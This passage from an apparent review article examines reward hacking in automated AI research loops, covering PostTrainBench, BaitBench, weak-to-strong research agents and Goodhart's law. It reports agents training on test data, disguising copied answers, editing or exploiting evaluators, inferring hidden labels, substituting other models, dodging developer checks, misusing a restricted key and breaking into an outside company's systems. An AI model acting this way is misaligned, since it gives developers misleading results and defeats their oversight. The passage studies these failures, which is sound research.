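They also compared three search methods, including one modelled on autoresearch. With Codex, the autoresearch-style method produced the largest gap of the three. With OpenCode, an open-source agent, it did better than a tree search. With Claude Code, the choice of method made little difference. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap.

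An earlier version of their study, on tasks where agents optimise code, shows more clearly what happens as a search goes on. In 46.8% of the runs on algorithm problems, the agent improved the score on a limited public set of test cases without improving it on the full set. On tasks to speed up code for graphics processors, the public score measured a routine in isolation and the private score measured the training speed of a whole model. In 73.8% of these runs, only the public score improved. The gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. When the agent was asked to check its own history for exploits after each public improvement, the share of hacked runs fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithm problems.

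### Performance gap recovered

The best-documented case of agents finding shortcuts comes from research on how people might supervise models that are more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this with two models, a weak one that stands in for the human supervisor and a strong one that learns from it. The procedure has three steps:

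1. Train the weak model on correct labels and measure its performance. Then have it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. Train the strong model on those labels and measure its performance.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how much of the distance to the ceiling the strong model covers with only weak supervision. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives it as a formula:

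PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) ÷ (ceiling − weak performance)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model reaches 75% with the weak model's labels, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A strong model that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. The formula magnifies noise because it divides by the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the ceiling. In this example, a change of one percentage point in the strong model's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

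When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Adding a loss term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues used PGR as the score for a research loop in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods, with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The agents worked in parallel, each from a different vaguely worded starting point, and shared findings and code. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two further tasks, judging whether a maths solution or a piece of code was correct, tested whether the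 methods transferred.

The researchers kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces. An agent could submit its predictions to a remote service any number of times, and the service returned a PGR score each time.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined running time was over 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Many of their ideas were reasonable research. One scored 0.75 by training the student only on the half of the examples whose weak labels agreed best with the student's internal representation of the data.

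Both figures come from what the researchers call a held-out test set. It contained examples that no model had trained on, some from different sources than the training data. But the agents saw their scores on it throughout and used them to choose what to try next, so 0.97 is a validation score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss how the agents exploited the service. The comparison with 0.23 also sets a week's work by two people against 800 hours of machine time, so it is better evidence of what the loop can reach than of how good each idea was.

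Across the three tasks, the agents found four ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- They used patterns in the datasets. On the maths task, the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one. On the coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which groups were more often correct.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, and in an extreme case used it to train the next generation of models.
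- They worked out some of the hidden labels from the way the score changed between submissions.
- On the coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary.

None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, although they had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to game. For example, they had balanced correct and incorrect code at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone would not reveal the label. When they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a companion post, states that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

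Both the selection of seeds and the recovery of labels depend on repeated scoring, but Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the exploits only if the limit was extremely tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits appeared. Restricting what each score reveals may work better against the recovery of labels. The Ladder, for example, releases a new score only after an improvement of a minimum size, and a single label changes the score by much less than that. But it would not prevent agents from exploiting the dataset patterns or running the code, because those raise the score by a lot.

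Methods that relied on the dataset patterns also did well on out-of-distribution test sets, the usual test for shortcuts. These sets contained competition problems from another source for maths and harder problems for coding. The methods' success makes sense if the new problems differed in subject or difficulty but the researchers produced the answers in the same way. If a model's most common answer is usually right on one set of maths problems, it may well be right on another.

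Majority voting is a reasonable way to answer maths questions. It counts as a shortcut here because the researchers wanted a method of learning from a weak supervisor, and majority voting ignores the supervisor. It therefore wouldn't help people supervise a model on a problem where majority voting fails. No test on similar maths problems can show this limitation, because majority voting answers them correctly.

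### What carried over to new tasks

To test whether the legitimate methods were specific to the chat data, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to the maths and coding tasks. They could retune settings such as learning rates but not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Its coding score was about twice that of the best hand-tuned method. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

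The team also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's post describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, well short of the best. The method estimates how often the weak labels are wrong and corrects them using the strong model's own preferences between replies. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to be useful. The researchers suspect they elicited them poorly, since they only asked the model to choose between A and B without letting it reason first. The trial is therefore a poor test of the loop's best work, but it shows how a method can depend on conditions that held for the small models and not for the large one.

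Only one of the two methods transferred, and both came from the same search, so the sample is too small to estimate how often such methods transfer. But both scored high on the original task, so a high score there doesn't guarantee transfer.

### What a held-out test can establish

A test on fresh examples from the same source can reliably show whether a program has only memorised its answers, if the test includes enough examples of each kind. The Quran study had two held-out recordings for testing whether a program rejects non-recitations. A program that rejects only 22% of such recordings would get both right about one time in 20, so a perfect score on those two is weak evidence that a program reliably rejects non-recitations.

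The score also must not influence later choices. In *SoL-Pi* (2026), which describes a loop that makes coding agents cheaper to run, the researchers freeze a candidate before the held-out test. They permanently reject any candidate that fails, and the loop doesn't use the result to decide what to try next. Researchers often find this rule hard to keep. Burns and colleagues admit in a footnote that they checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development. They compensated by leaving their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks untouched throughout the project.

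Strict testing of this kind catches bad changes. In the molecular-property study by Ning and colleagues, adding training data from outside sources raised the validation score on one suite by 0.022 but lowered the test score by 0.019. The researchers had removed every test molecule from the added data, so leaked answers can't have distorted the result. They think the new data made the training set less similar to the test molecules.

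A model that relies on a shortcut will score well on any test data where the shortcut also works, however carefully the researchers guard that data. Data from another source helps only if it breaks the pattern the model relies on. In the example of the stars and moons, the moons were also smaller than the stars, so a network could have told them apart by counting white pixels. Geirhos and colleagues note that pictures with stars and moons of random sizes would expose that shortcut. Those pictures would not expose a network that relies on position unless the researchers also moved the shapes around.

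Tests can also leave out a whole part of the task. Zhao and colleagues ran their held-out tests on a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had used a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, and it passed them all. It passed 83.3% of the held-out tests. In nearly all of the failures, the compiler accepted a program with an error that a C compiler should reject, such as a function call with too many arguments. Every program in the standard suite was valid, so adding more tests of that kind would not have revealed the problem.

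## Raising the score without doing the task

An agent can raise its score without improving anything by training on the test questions, altering the evaluator, submitting someone else's model, or exploiting the conditions under which the evaluator measures the score. Agents have done all four on PostTrainBench, a benchmark whose task resembles that of an autoresearch loop.

### How PostTrainBench works

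*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, and ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise the model's score on a target benchmark. The agent has internet access and chooses the data and training method itself. Four base models and seven benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to medical advice, make 28 combinations. The agent may not train on test data, edit the evaluator or start from any other model. After each run, a language model checks the agent's work for cheating, and a run that fails gets the untrained model's score.

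Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' official instruction-tuned versions averaged 51.1%. Newer agents have come closer to the official versions. On one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 44.8% for the official version.

In Rank and colleagues' setup, the agents can run a script as often as they like to score their model on the same benchmark used for the final test. The final result is therefore closer to a validation score, although the paper calls the final test set held out.

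The overall average also makes some cheating very profitable. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 ÷ (official model's score − base model's score)

so benchmarks on which the official models gained little count for more. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, the official models score 36.2% and the base models 8.5%. This gives GPQA about 22% of the total weight. An agent that made all four models memorise the GPQA answers, and did nothing else, would add about 21 points to its average. Opus 4.6 added 15.7 points with all its work on the seven benchmarks.

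### Training on the test data

Most agents mentioned the rules as they worked. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model for HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, after writing a filter that removed HumanEval problems from the training data. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%.

When Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents, they had a language model audit the code, training scripts and data of every run. It flagged contamination 23 times, across five agents. In one blatant case, MiniMax M2.5 repeated all of GPQA ten times in its training data and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Other agents wrote test questions into their scripts and labelled them synthetic examples, and in one case Opus 4.6 made cosmetic changes that hid the copying. Agents also studied which test questions their model got wrong and wrote training data to match,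 or used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test.

Opus 4.6 drew 12 of the flags in 84 runs, an average of one in every seven runs, but they were concentrated on HumanEval, which accounted for eight. Opus had three HumanEval runs with each of the four base models, and the audit found no contamination in any of its runs with SmolLM3, one of the four. If no run drew more than one flag, Opus cheated in eight of the nine remaining HumanEval runs.

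Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents seem better at finding ways to cheat. Opus did cheat more skilfully than the others, but the scores don't show a general link between capability and cheating. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 both cheated and finished near the bottom.

An agent can also train on test data by mistake. The public copy of BFCL, a benchmark of function calling (writing correctly formed requests to other software), has a subset named "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on this subset by mistake, and its BFCL runs were contaminated for three of the four base models. The same agent produced one of the paper's headline results, a model that scored 89% on BFCL against 67% for Google's official version. The audit should have reset that score if the run had used the test questions,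 so the result is presumably valid, provided the judge assessed the run correctly. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind make mistakes, and Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Autoresearch* that current research agents are not good enough at locating reward hacks.

### BaitBench's planted shortcuts

PostTrainBench records cheating when it occurs. Prasad and colleagues built BaitBench to measure how often agents take a shortcut that they could ignore. Each task has a training table, a public test table that the evaluator scores, and a hidden test table with the shortcut removed. A large difference between the public and hidden scores therefore exposes a false gain.

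One task is to predict a number for each row of a table, where several rows come from the same entity, such as one user or one device:

target = signal from the features + the entity's own offset + noise

The signal and the offset each account for about 40% of the variance, and the noise for 20%. A model that does the intended task can learn only the signal, so its typical error is √0.6, or 0.77 standard deviations of the target. But each entity in the public test has four rows in the training data. A program that averages those four targets captures both the signal and the offset, which reduces its error to √(0.2 + 0.2/4), or 0.5. The hidden table contains only new entities, so the program has no training targets to average for them.

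In another task, every test row has four near-copies in the training data with the same target, so a program that copies the target from one of them makes no error. The labels in the third task are random with even odds, so an honest agent should report that it cannot beat 50%.

Seven agents each made 180 runs. Two language models judged whether each submitted solution was a reward hack, and they agreed on 93.6% of the runs. The instructions for half the runs were only to get the best score and not to use the test labels. The instructions for the other half added a validity rule, which required the agent to discard any gain that depended on leakage, duplicated rows or overlapping entities. The table gives the share of runs that the judges classified as reward hacking.

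| Agent | Score only | With validity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's low rate is misleading because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs with logged experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

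The type of shortcut mattered much more than the instructions. Agents exploited the overlapping entities in 82.5% of runs and the duplicated rows in 72.5%, but the judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of runs on the task with random labels. That last figure leaves out some misconduct. Agents often used the forbidden test labels to compare candidate models, but the judges counted this as reward hacking only if it affected the submitted solution.

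The cheating rate also fell as tables grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because more data makes the legitimate signal easier to learn. The rate did not fall in cases with overlapping entities, where the lookup remained the easiest way to get a good score.

The validity rule made a clear difference only to GPT-5.4 and, to a lesser extent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had more effect on what agents wrote. In matched pairs of runs where an agent cheated both with and without the rule, the share of write-ups that openly questioned the method's validity rose from 9.7% without the rule to 26.5% with it, though the agents still submitted the solution. Prasad and colleagues also tried making agents label each experiment valid, invalid or unsure before submission. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, 56.3% cheated with this requirement and 55.6% without it.

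These rates probably overstate how often agents knowingly did something wrong. When the instructions ask only for the lowest error and the test contains the same entities as the training data, looking up an entity's past values is a sensible method. A shop that forecasts what its regular customers will spend should use their past spending. Copying from similar rows is also an ordinary technique, nearest-neighbour prediction, which an agent could try in good faith. The 54.0% rate in the runs with the validity rule is better evidence of misconduct, because that rule named both shortcuts and told agents not to keep them.

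### Why autoresearch users report little cheating

Prasad and colleagues say that people have reported far less cheating in Karpathy's autoresearch than in PostTrainBench, even though autoresearch has many more users. They ran the original autoresearch with five agents and saw no cheating. They then told agents that a funding decision depended on the results, or set targets that no agent could reach, and still saw no clear case of it.

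They offer two explanations. Autoresearch makes the agent follow a scientific routine of commits, logs and reverts, and its instructions are longer and clearer. To test the first explanation, they removed the rules in PostTrainBench that forbid specific cheats, then ran it with and without a one-line instruction to log experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in two of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. This is very weak evidence. If the instruction had no effect and two of the six runs were going to involve cheating anyway, both would fall in the group without it one time in five.

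BaitBench is a much larger test, and its results count against both explanations. Its instructions closely follow those of autoresearch, including the experiment log and the order to loop forever, and the agents still cheated in more than half of the runs. The Quran study by Askarbekuly and colleagues is also evidence against them, since Codex hard-coded answers there in a similar loop.

Explicit prohibitions may prevent more cheating than the routine does, but the evidence is weak. Claude cheated in four of five HumanEval runs when PostTrainBench's specific rules were removed, and Opus 4.6 also cheated in most of its HumanEval runs with the rules in place.

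The task is a more likely explanation than the instructions. An autoresearch agent can always try another learning rate or layer size, and Prasad and colleagues noticed that having so many legitimate small changes to try gives an agent less reason to cheat. PostTrainBench agents work with public benchmarks whose answers they can download. Researchers could separate the effects of the task and the instructions by planting a shortcut in the autoresearch task without changing its instructions.

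Some of the difference may also come from how closely people check the runs. Rank and colleagues had a judge examine every PostTrainBench run, while many autoresearch users probably read only the score and a short log. The clean runs by Prasad and colleagues suggest that cheating in autoresearch really is uncommon, but they ran only a few.

### Changing or exploiting the evaluator

In early trials of PostTrainBench, a Codex agent edited the evaluation software so that it reported higher scores. Rank and colleagues responded by tightening the instructions and adding the judge. Prasad and colleagues cite another benchmark, by Atinafu and Cohen, in which agents manipulated the evaluator in about half of their runs.

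An agent can also exploit a flaw in the evaluator without editing it. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to rewrite code for graphics processors, and reported very large speed-ups. Outside users tested the published code and found that some of it was slower than the code it was meant to replace. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluator that let some programs avoid the check for correct results. A program that skips part of the work can easily be fast, so a search that selects for speed will favour it. The size of the speed-ups made outsiders suspicious, and a false gain of 5% from the same flaw would have attracted much less attention.

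Agents trying to beat an evaluator can also break into other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

### Submitting a different model

The easiest way to score well on PostTrainBench is to submit the official instruction-tuned model, which averages more than twice the best agent's score. In an early trial, Claude downloaded such a model instead of training the one it was given. Kimi K2.5 did the same in the main evaluation after its own attempts produced only garbage, and explained this in a script comment. In another run, Claude considered using the official model, reread the instructions and decided against it.

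An agent can also make the substitute itself. One developer set up a loop similar to autoresearch to build a player for gomoku, a board game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. The agent had to train a neural network for up to five minutes by having it play against itself, then choose moves with a search guided by the network. The score was a weighted win rate against three opponents, with 70% of the weight on the strongest, a conventional search program.

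On its second attempt the agent scored 99.3%, and the loop kept the change. The logged training time was zero seconds. The agent had saved an untrained network to satisfy the required format and written a good conventional search program that played without using it.

The developer added checks that training took a minimum time and that the program used the network during play. The agent responded by running the network once per move and throwing away the output. It built what the task called for only when the developer required many more uses of the network per move. The best score over 16 further attempts was 26.7%, below the 30% that a player would score by always beating the two weak opponents and always losing to the strong one.

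Denying the agent access to the evaluator and the opponents' code did not prevent the substitution. The agent also immediately got around the first version of the check on the network, which was a rule in the code. This is an exception to the developer's conclusion that the agent found a way around every rule in the prompt but none in the code.

### Exploiting the conditions of the measurement

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible. In its 2026 observations on agents that attempted the speedrun, METR reports that some froze weights (stopped updating part of the model) and others stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. The contest's human maintainer had to separate the brittle gains from the legitimate ones.

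Stopping early is hard to judge because the model does reach the target. Suppose that, near the end of training, the loss falls by 0.001 every ten steps, and that changing the seed shifts the final loss with a standard deviation of 0.001. If an agent fixes the length of training at the step where a typical run just reaches the target, about half of all reruns will miss it. To reach the target in 98% of runs, the agent would need a margin of two standard deviations, or 20 more steps. An entry that skips those 20 steps finishes sooner without improving the training method, and it misses the target more often.

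Freezing weights makes the remaining steps take less compute, and people use it for good reasons. Whether it counts as an improvement here depends on what the contest is for. It is a useful discovery if it also speeds up training at other target losses and model sizes, but it doesn't help people train models if it works only in the last steps before this contest's target loss.

Agents can also use help that the rules forbid. Some PostTrainBench evaluations use an OpenAI model to grade answers, so agents are given a key to that model, which they may use only for grading. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it could not use the key to generate training data. At about seven hours, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then.

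Agents can exploit repeated scoring. In the study by Wen and colleagues, they inferred hidden labels from changes in the score.

### Where legitimate optimisation ends

Written rules are never complete, so they can't reliably separate doing the task from merely raising the score. When Prasad and colleagues removed PostTrainBench's prohibitions, an agent that trained on the test broke no rule, but the resulting model was just as useless as if the rules had forbidden it.

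The developer has to throw the model away whether or not the agent meant to cheat. This was true both for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which apparently misunderstood the label on the BFCL data, and for MiniMax M2.5, which wrote in a comment that it was overfitting. Intent matters more for deciding what to fix, since a clearer label could have prevented the BFCL mistake but would not have stopped MiniMax M2.5. Prasad and colleagues looked for signs of awareness in what agents wrote about 681 hacked solutions. In 59% of them, the agent identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In most of the others, it mentioned only a general concern about overfitting or showed no awareness at all.

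Prasad and colleagues rely mainly on whether the gain survives on new data. This criterion catches memorised answers and BaitBench's planted shortcuts, but it misses the gomoku program, which would presumably keep beating new opponents of similar strength. The search program was a reward hack because the developer wanted to find out how well a neural network could learn the game. If the developer had only wanted a strong player, the program would have been an excellent result, and requiring a neural network would have been a mistake in the instructions.

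Whether a change counts as doing the task therefore depends on the intended goal. A practical test is whether the developer would still want the change after reading an honest description of how it raised the score. A developer might accept "The program looks up each customer's past spending", depending on whether the program will be used on the same customers, but would not accept "The training data contains the test questions". Agents often supply such a description themselves, as Kimi and MiniMax did in their comments, although Opus 4.6 disguised some of its copying.

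The *Leaderboard Integrity Update* from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, distinguishes reward hacking by an agent from cheating by the person who submits it. A submitter cheats by altering the benchmark to the agent's advantage or by giving the agent information about specific tasks. This distinction is less clear in a research loop, because the agent that edits the training code prepares another model for the test, much as a submitter would. If the agent puts test questions into that model's training data, it is doing what Terminal-Bench would call cheating if a person did it.

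Some gains pass all of these tests, but their value is still uncertain. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, a page that tracks the benchmark's results, describes the combined score as a measure of broad post-training competence. But each agent trains a separate model for each benchmark, so a high average can come from 28 models that are each specialised for one benchmark. The model that beat Google's at function calling was one of these. The agent had optimised it for function calling alone, while Google had built its version for general use.

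## Real gains on the metric that do not serve the goal

A model built only for function calling can legitimately get a high score and still disappoint a developer who wanted a general assistant. A loop that selects on the metric can widen this gap between the metric and the goal.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a metric can break its relationship with the goal.

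The regressional form of Goodhart's law requires only an imperfect metric. Its simplest model, which also underlies shrinkage, is metric = goal + noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. This noise includes the luck of a random seed, but also anything that the metric counts and the goal doesn't, and gains of this second kind recur when the run is repeated. Validation loss, for example, covers addresses and website boilerplate as well as reasoning, so the edit with the lowest loss may owe part of its lead to better prediction of boilerplate.

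In the extremal form, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but optimisation pushes the system outside it. For models of the usual shapes, a lower loss after five minutes may well predict a lower loss after a day. But a loop that keeps shrinking the model and raising the learning rate can reach designs where it no longer does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. A shrinkage estimate can correct for regressional error in advance, but not for a relationship that stops holding.

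The causal form arises when an intervention raises the metric in a way that does not advance the goal. Suppose a language model that judges answers tends to rate long ones higher, and well-informed answers also tend to be long. A loop that trains another model to write longer answers will then raise that model's win rate without making its answers better informed.

The adversarial form involves a second party with its own goal. A coding agent that pursues the score may find a way to raise it that the developers never considered, as Codex did when it stored the compiler's outputs in a table. The first three forms can occur even if the agent is honest. Several forms often occur together.

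### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make things worse. They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a reward function scores the results. Write J₁ for a policy's expected proxy reward and J₂ for its expected true reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

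J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although these are worth 1 and 2 points to the owner. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse result above a better one, because the kitchen's one point can at most cancel a difference in the other two rooms.

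This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 for the owner, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that proxies are generally hackable, meaning that a change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If policies can vary their action probabilities freely, even within a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions never disagree about whether a small change is an improvement, they must increase in the same direction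 and so rank all the policies the same way. For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but a developer may not have picked one.

The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. A research loop chooses between programs, so the definition of hackability applies to it directly but the theorems don't. A metric is hackable if it and the goal rank even one pair of programs in opposite orders, which is true of almost any practical metric. The definition is therefore too strict to be much use as a warning, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. The definition also counts policies that an optimiser would never encounter. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

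Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy, and call it hackable if optimising it fully leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the earlier one. For a research loop, the natural reference is the starting code. If a loop reports twice its real improvement, the report is misleading, but the loop isn't reward hacking by this definition, because the model still got better.

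El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether a gain on the metric is useless or harmful depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. Hard optimisation is more likely to do harm if the distribution is long-tailed, meaning that very large discrepancies are rare but not negligible.

### The overoptimisation curve

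Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) measured how true reward changes as optimisation against a proxy increases. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. In one version, a language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy selects the best. As n increases, the gold model's score for the selected answer rises and then falls.

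To compare different methods, they measure optimisation by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers' distribution has moved from the original model's. For the best of n samples,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, the true reward follows the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first term is the benefit of selecting on a proxy that is partly right, and the second is the growing cost of its errors.

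With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the true reward is 1.25. The KL divergence there is 6.25, so ln n is about 7.25 and n is about 1,400. Most of the gain comes early, since 10 samples already give a reward of 0.90 and 100 give 1.18. The decline after the peak is gradual because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The reward is still 1.22 at 10,000 samples and 1.02 at a million, and it doesn't return to zero until about 200 billion. The proxy score keeps rising meanwhile, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell that the peak has passed.

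In the same study, Gao and colleagues found a curve of a different form when they trained the model by reinforcement learning instead.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the measurement to the amount of data used to train the proxy. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model and recorded the highest true reward each could reach. This maximum grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in M, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a fit with log M was almost as good, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth was slow either way. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of optimisation, measured in KL, grows only with the logarithm of M.

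### Repeated selection

The peak at 1,400 samples came from best-of-n sampling, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop a keep-if-better loop. Best-of-n sampling draws independent answers from a fixed model and selects once. A loop selects repeatedly among edits to code that earlier selections produced, and the agent adapts its proposals to the scores it has seen.

Selecting repeatedly can apply far more optimisation than selecting once from the same number of trials. Suppose a loop runs 700 experiments and keeps 20 changes, each the best of 35 proposals. Each selection has a KL divergence of 2.6, so all 20 can reach a total of 52, relative to a process that makes 20 edits without selecting. Choosing once from all 700 gives 5.6. The loop could therefore reach the point where more optimisation harms the goal much sooner, though it might never get there if the metric is good enough.

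*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied repeated optimisation in creative writing. A language model wrote pairs of stories, a judge model picked the better of each pair, and training made the writer more likely to produce stories like the winners. A larger, fixed judge rated the writer throughout training. When one four-billion-parameter judge picked the winners, the writer's rating from the larger judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

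They also found that a more accurate judge can be a worse one to optimise against. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with the larger judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, optimising against a judge that gave only a verdict produced the writer with the higher peak rating. A shared bias may explain part of this, because the larger judge also gives only a verdict and was trained by the same method as those judges. A limited follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. The result is still a reason not to choose a loop's metric only by how well it agrees with the goal on ordinary examples, since optimisation produces other kinds of examples.

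### Short runs, one machine and a single number

A five-minute training run favours designs that learn quickly at the start. Suppose that, after t minutes of training, design A scores 0.95 + 0.15/√t bits per byte and design B scores 0.90 + 0.30/√t, where lower is better. After five minutes, A scores 1.017 and B scores 1.034, so the loop keeps A. B overtakes A after nine minutes, and by 100 minutes B scores 0.930 and A scores 0.965. Repeating the five-minute test with more seeds would confirm A's early lead without showing that B is better for longer runs.

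Small batches and small models are the most likely to benefit from short runs. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, ran Karpathy's nanochat loop with 30 minutes per experiment, and the largest single improvement there too came from a smaller batch. Short runs may also give worse scores to models trained with protection against overfitting, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A model that sees each piece of text only once has little chance to memorise it, so dropout slows its training somewhat and brings little benefit. A longer run that repeats its data may need that protection.

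Running every test on one machine rewards settings that suit that machine. If an edit cuts the time per update by 10% on a particular GPU, the model gets about 11% more updates in the same training time, and its final loss falls even though it learns no more from each update. The gain is real for anyone with the same GPU, but on a different one the edit may be slower or need more memory than is available. Logging the number of updates alongside the final loss helps reviewers see whether an improvement came from faster updates or better learning.

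A single average can also hide rare failures. Suppose an edit improves 99.9% of the validation text by 0.002 bits per byte but makes the remaining 0.1%, perhaps text in one minority language, worse by a full bit per byte. The average still improves by about 0.001, so a loop that accepts any improvement keeps the edit. Abilities that the metric doesn't test are even less protected. A loop that trains a model on school mathematics and scores only school mathematics would keep an edit that raised the score but made the model worse at French or more willing to help with a dangerous request.

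### Changes that help only together

The loop reverts every edit that fails to improve the score, so it can't pass through a temporary loss to reach a larger gain. Suppose the current code scores 1.000 bits per byte. A new architecture alone worsens the score to 1.004 because the old learning rate doesn't suit it, and a new learning rate alone worsens it to 1.006. Together they improve it to 0.985, but a loop that tries them one at a time rejects both.

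An agent that understands the code can avoid this by making both changes in one edit, but only if it foresees that they will work together. A simple tuner that varies one setting at a time can't do this. Systems that keep a population of programs, such as AlphaEvolve, can also retain a temporarily worse program and build on it.

The acceptance rule also affects which ideas survive. He and colleagues argue that small adjustments to training settings produce small but dependable gains, while structural changes could produce larger gains but often make the score worse. The loop therefore accepts a larger share of the adjustments. It also shows the agent its past successes, which encourages more proposals of the same kind.

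The two effects compound. Suppose that 60% of proposals are small adjustments and 40% are structural changes, and that the loop accepts 10% of the adjustments and 5% of the structural changes. Adjustments then make up 75% of accepted edits. If the agent's next proposals follow that mix, the share rises to 86%, and one round later to 92%. This happens whether or not the best remaining ideas are small adjustments.

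### Many edits, few ideas

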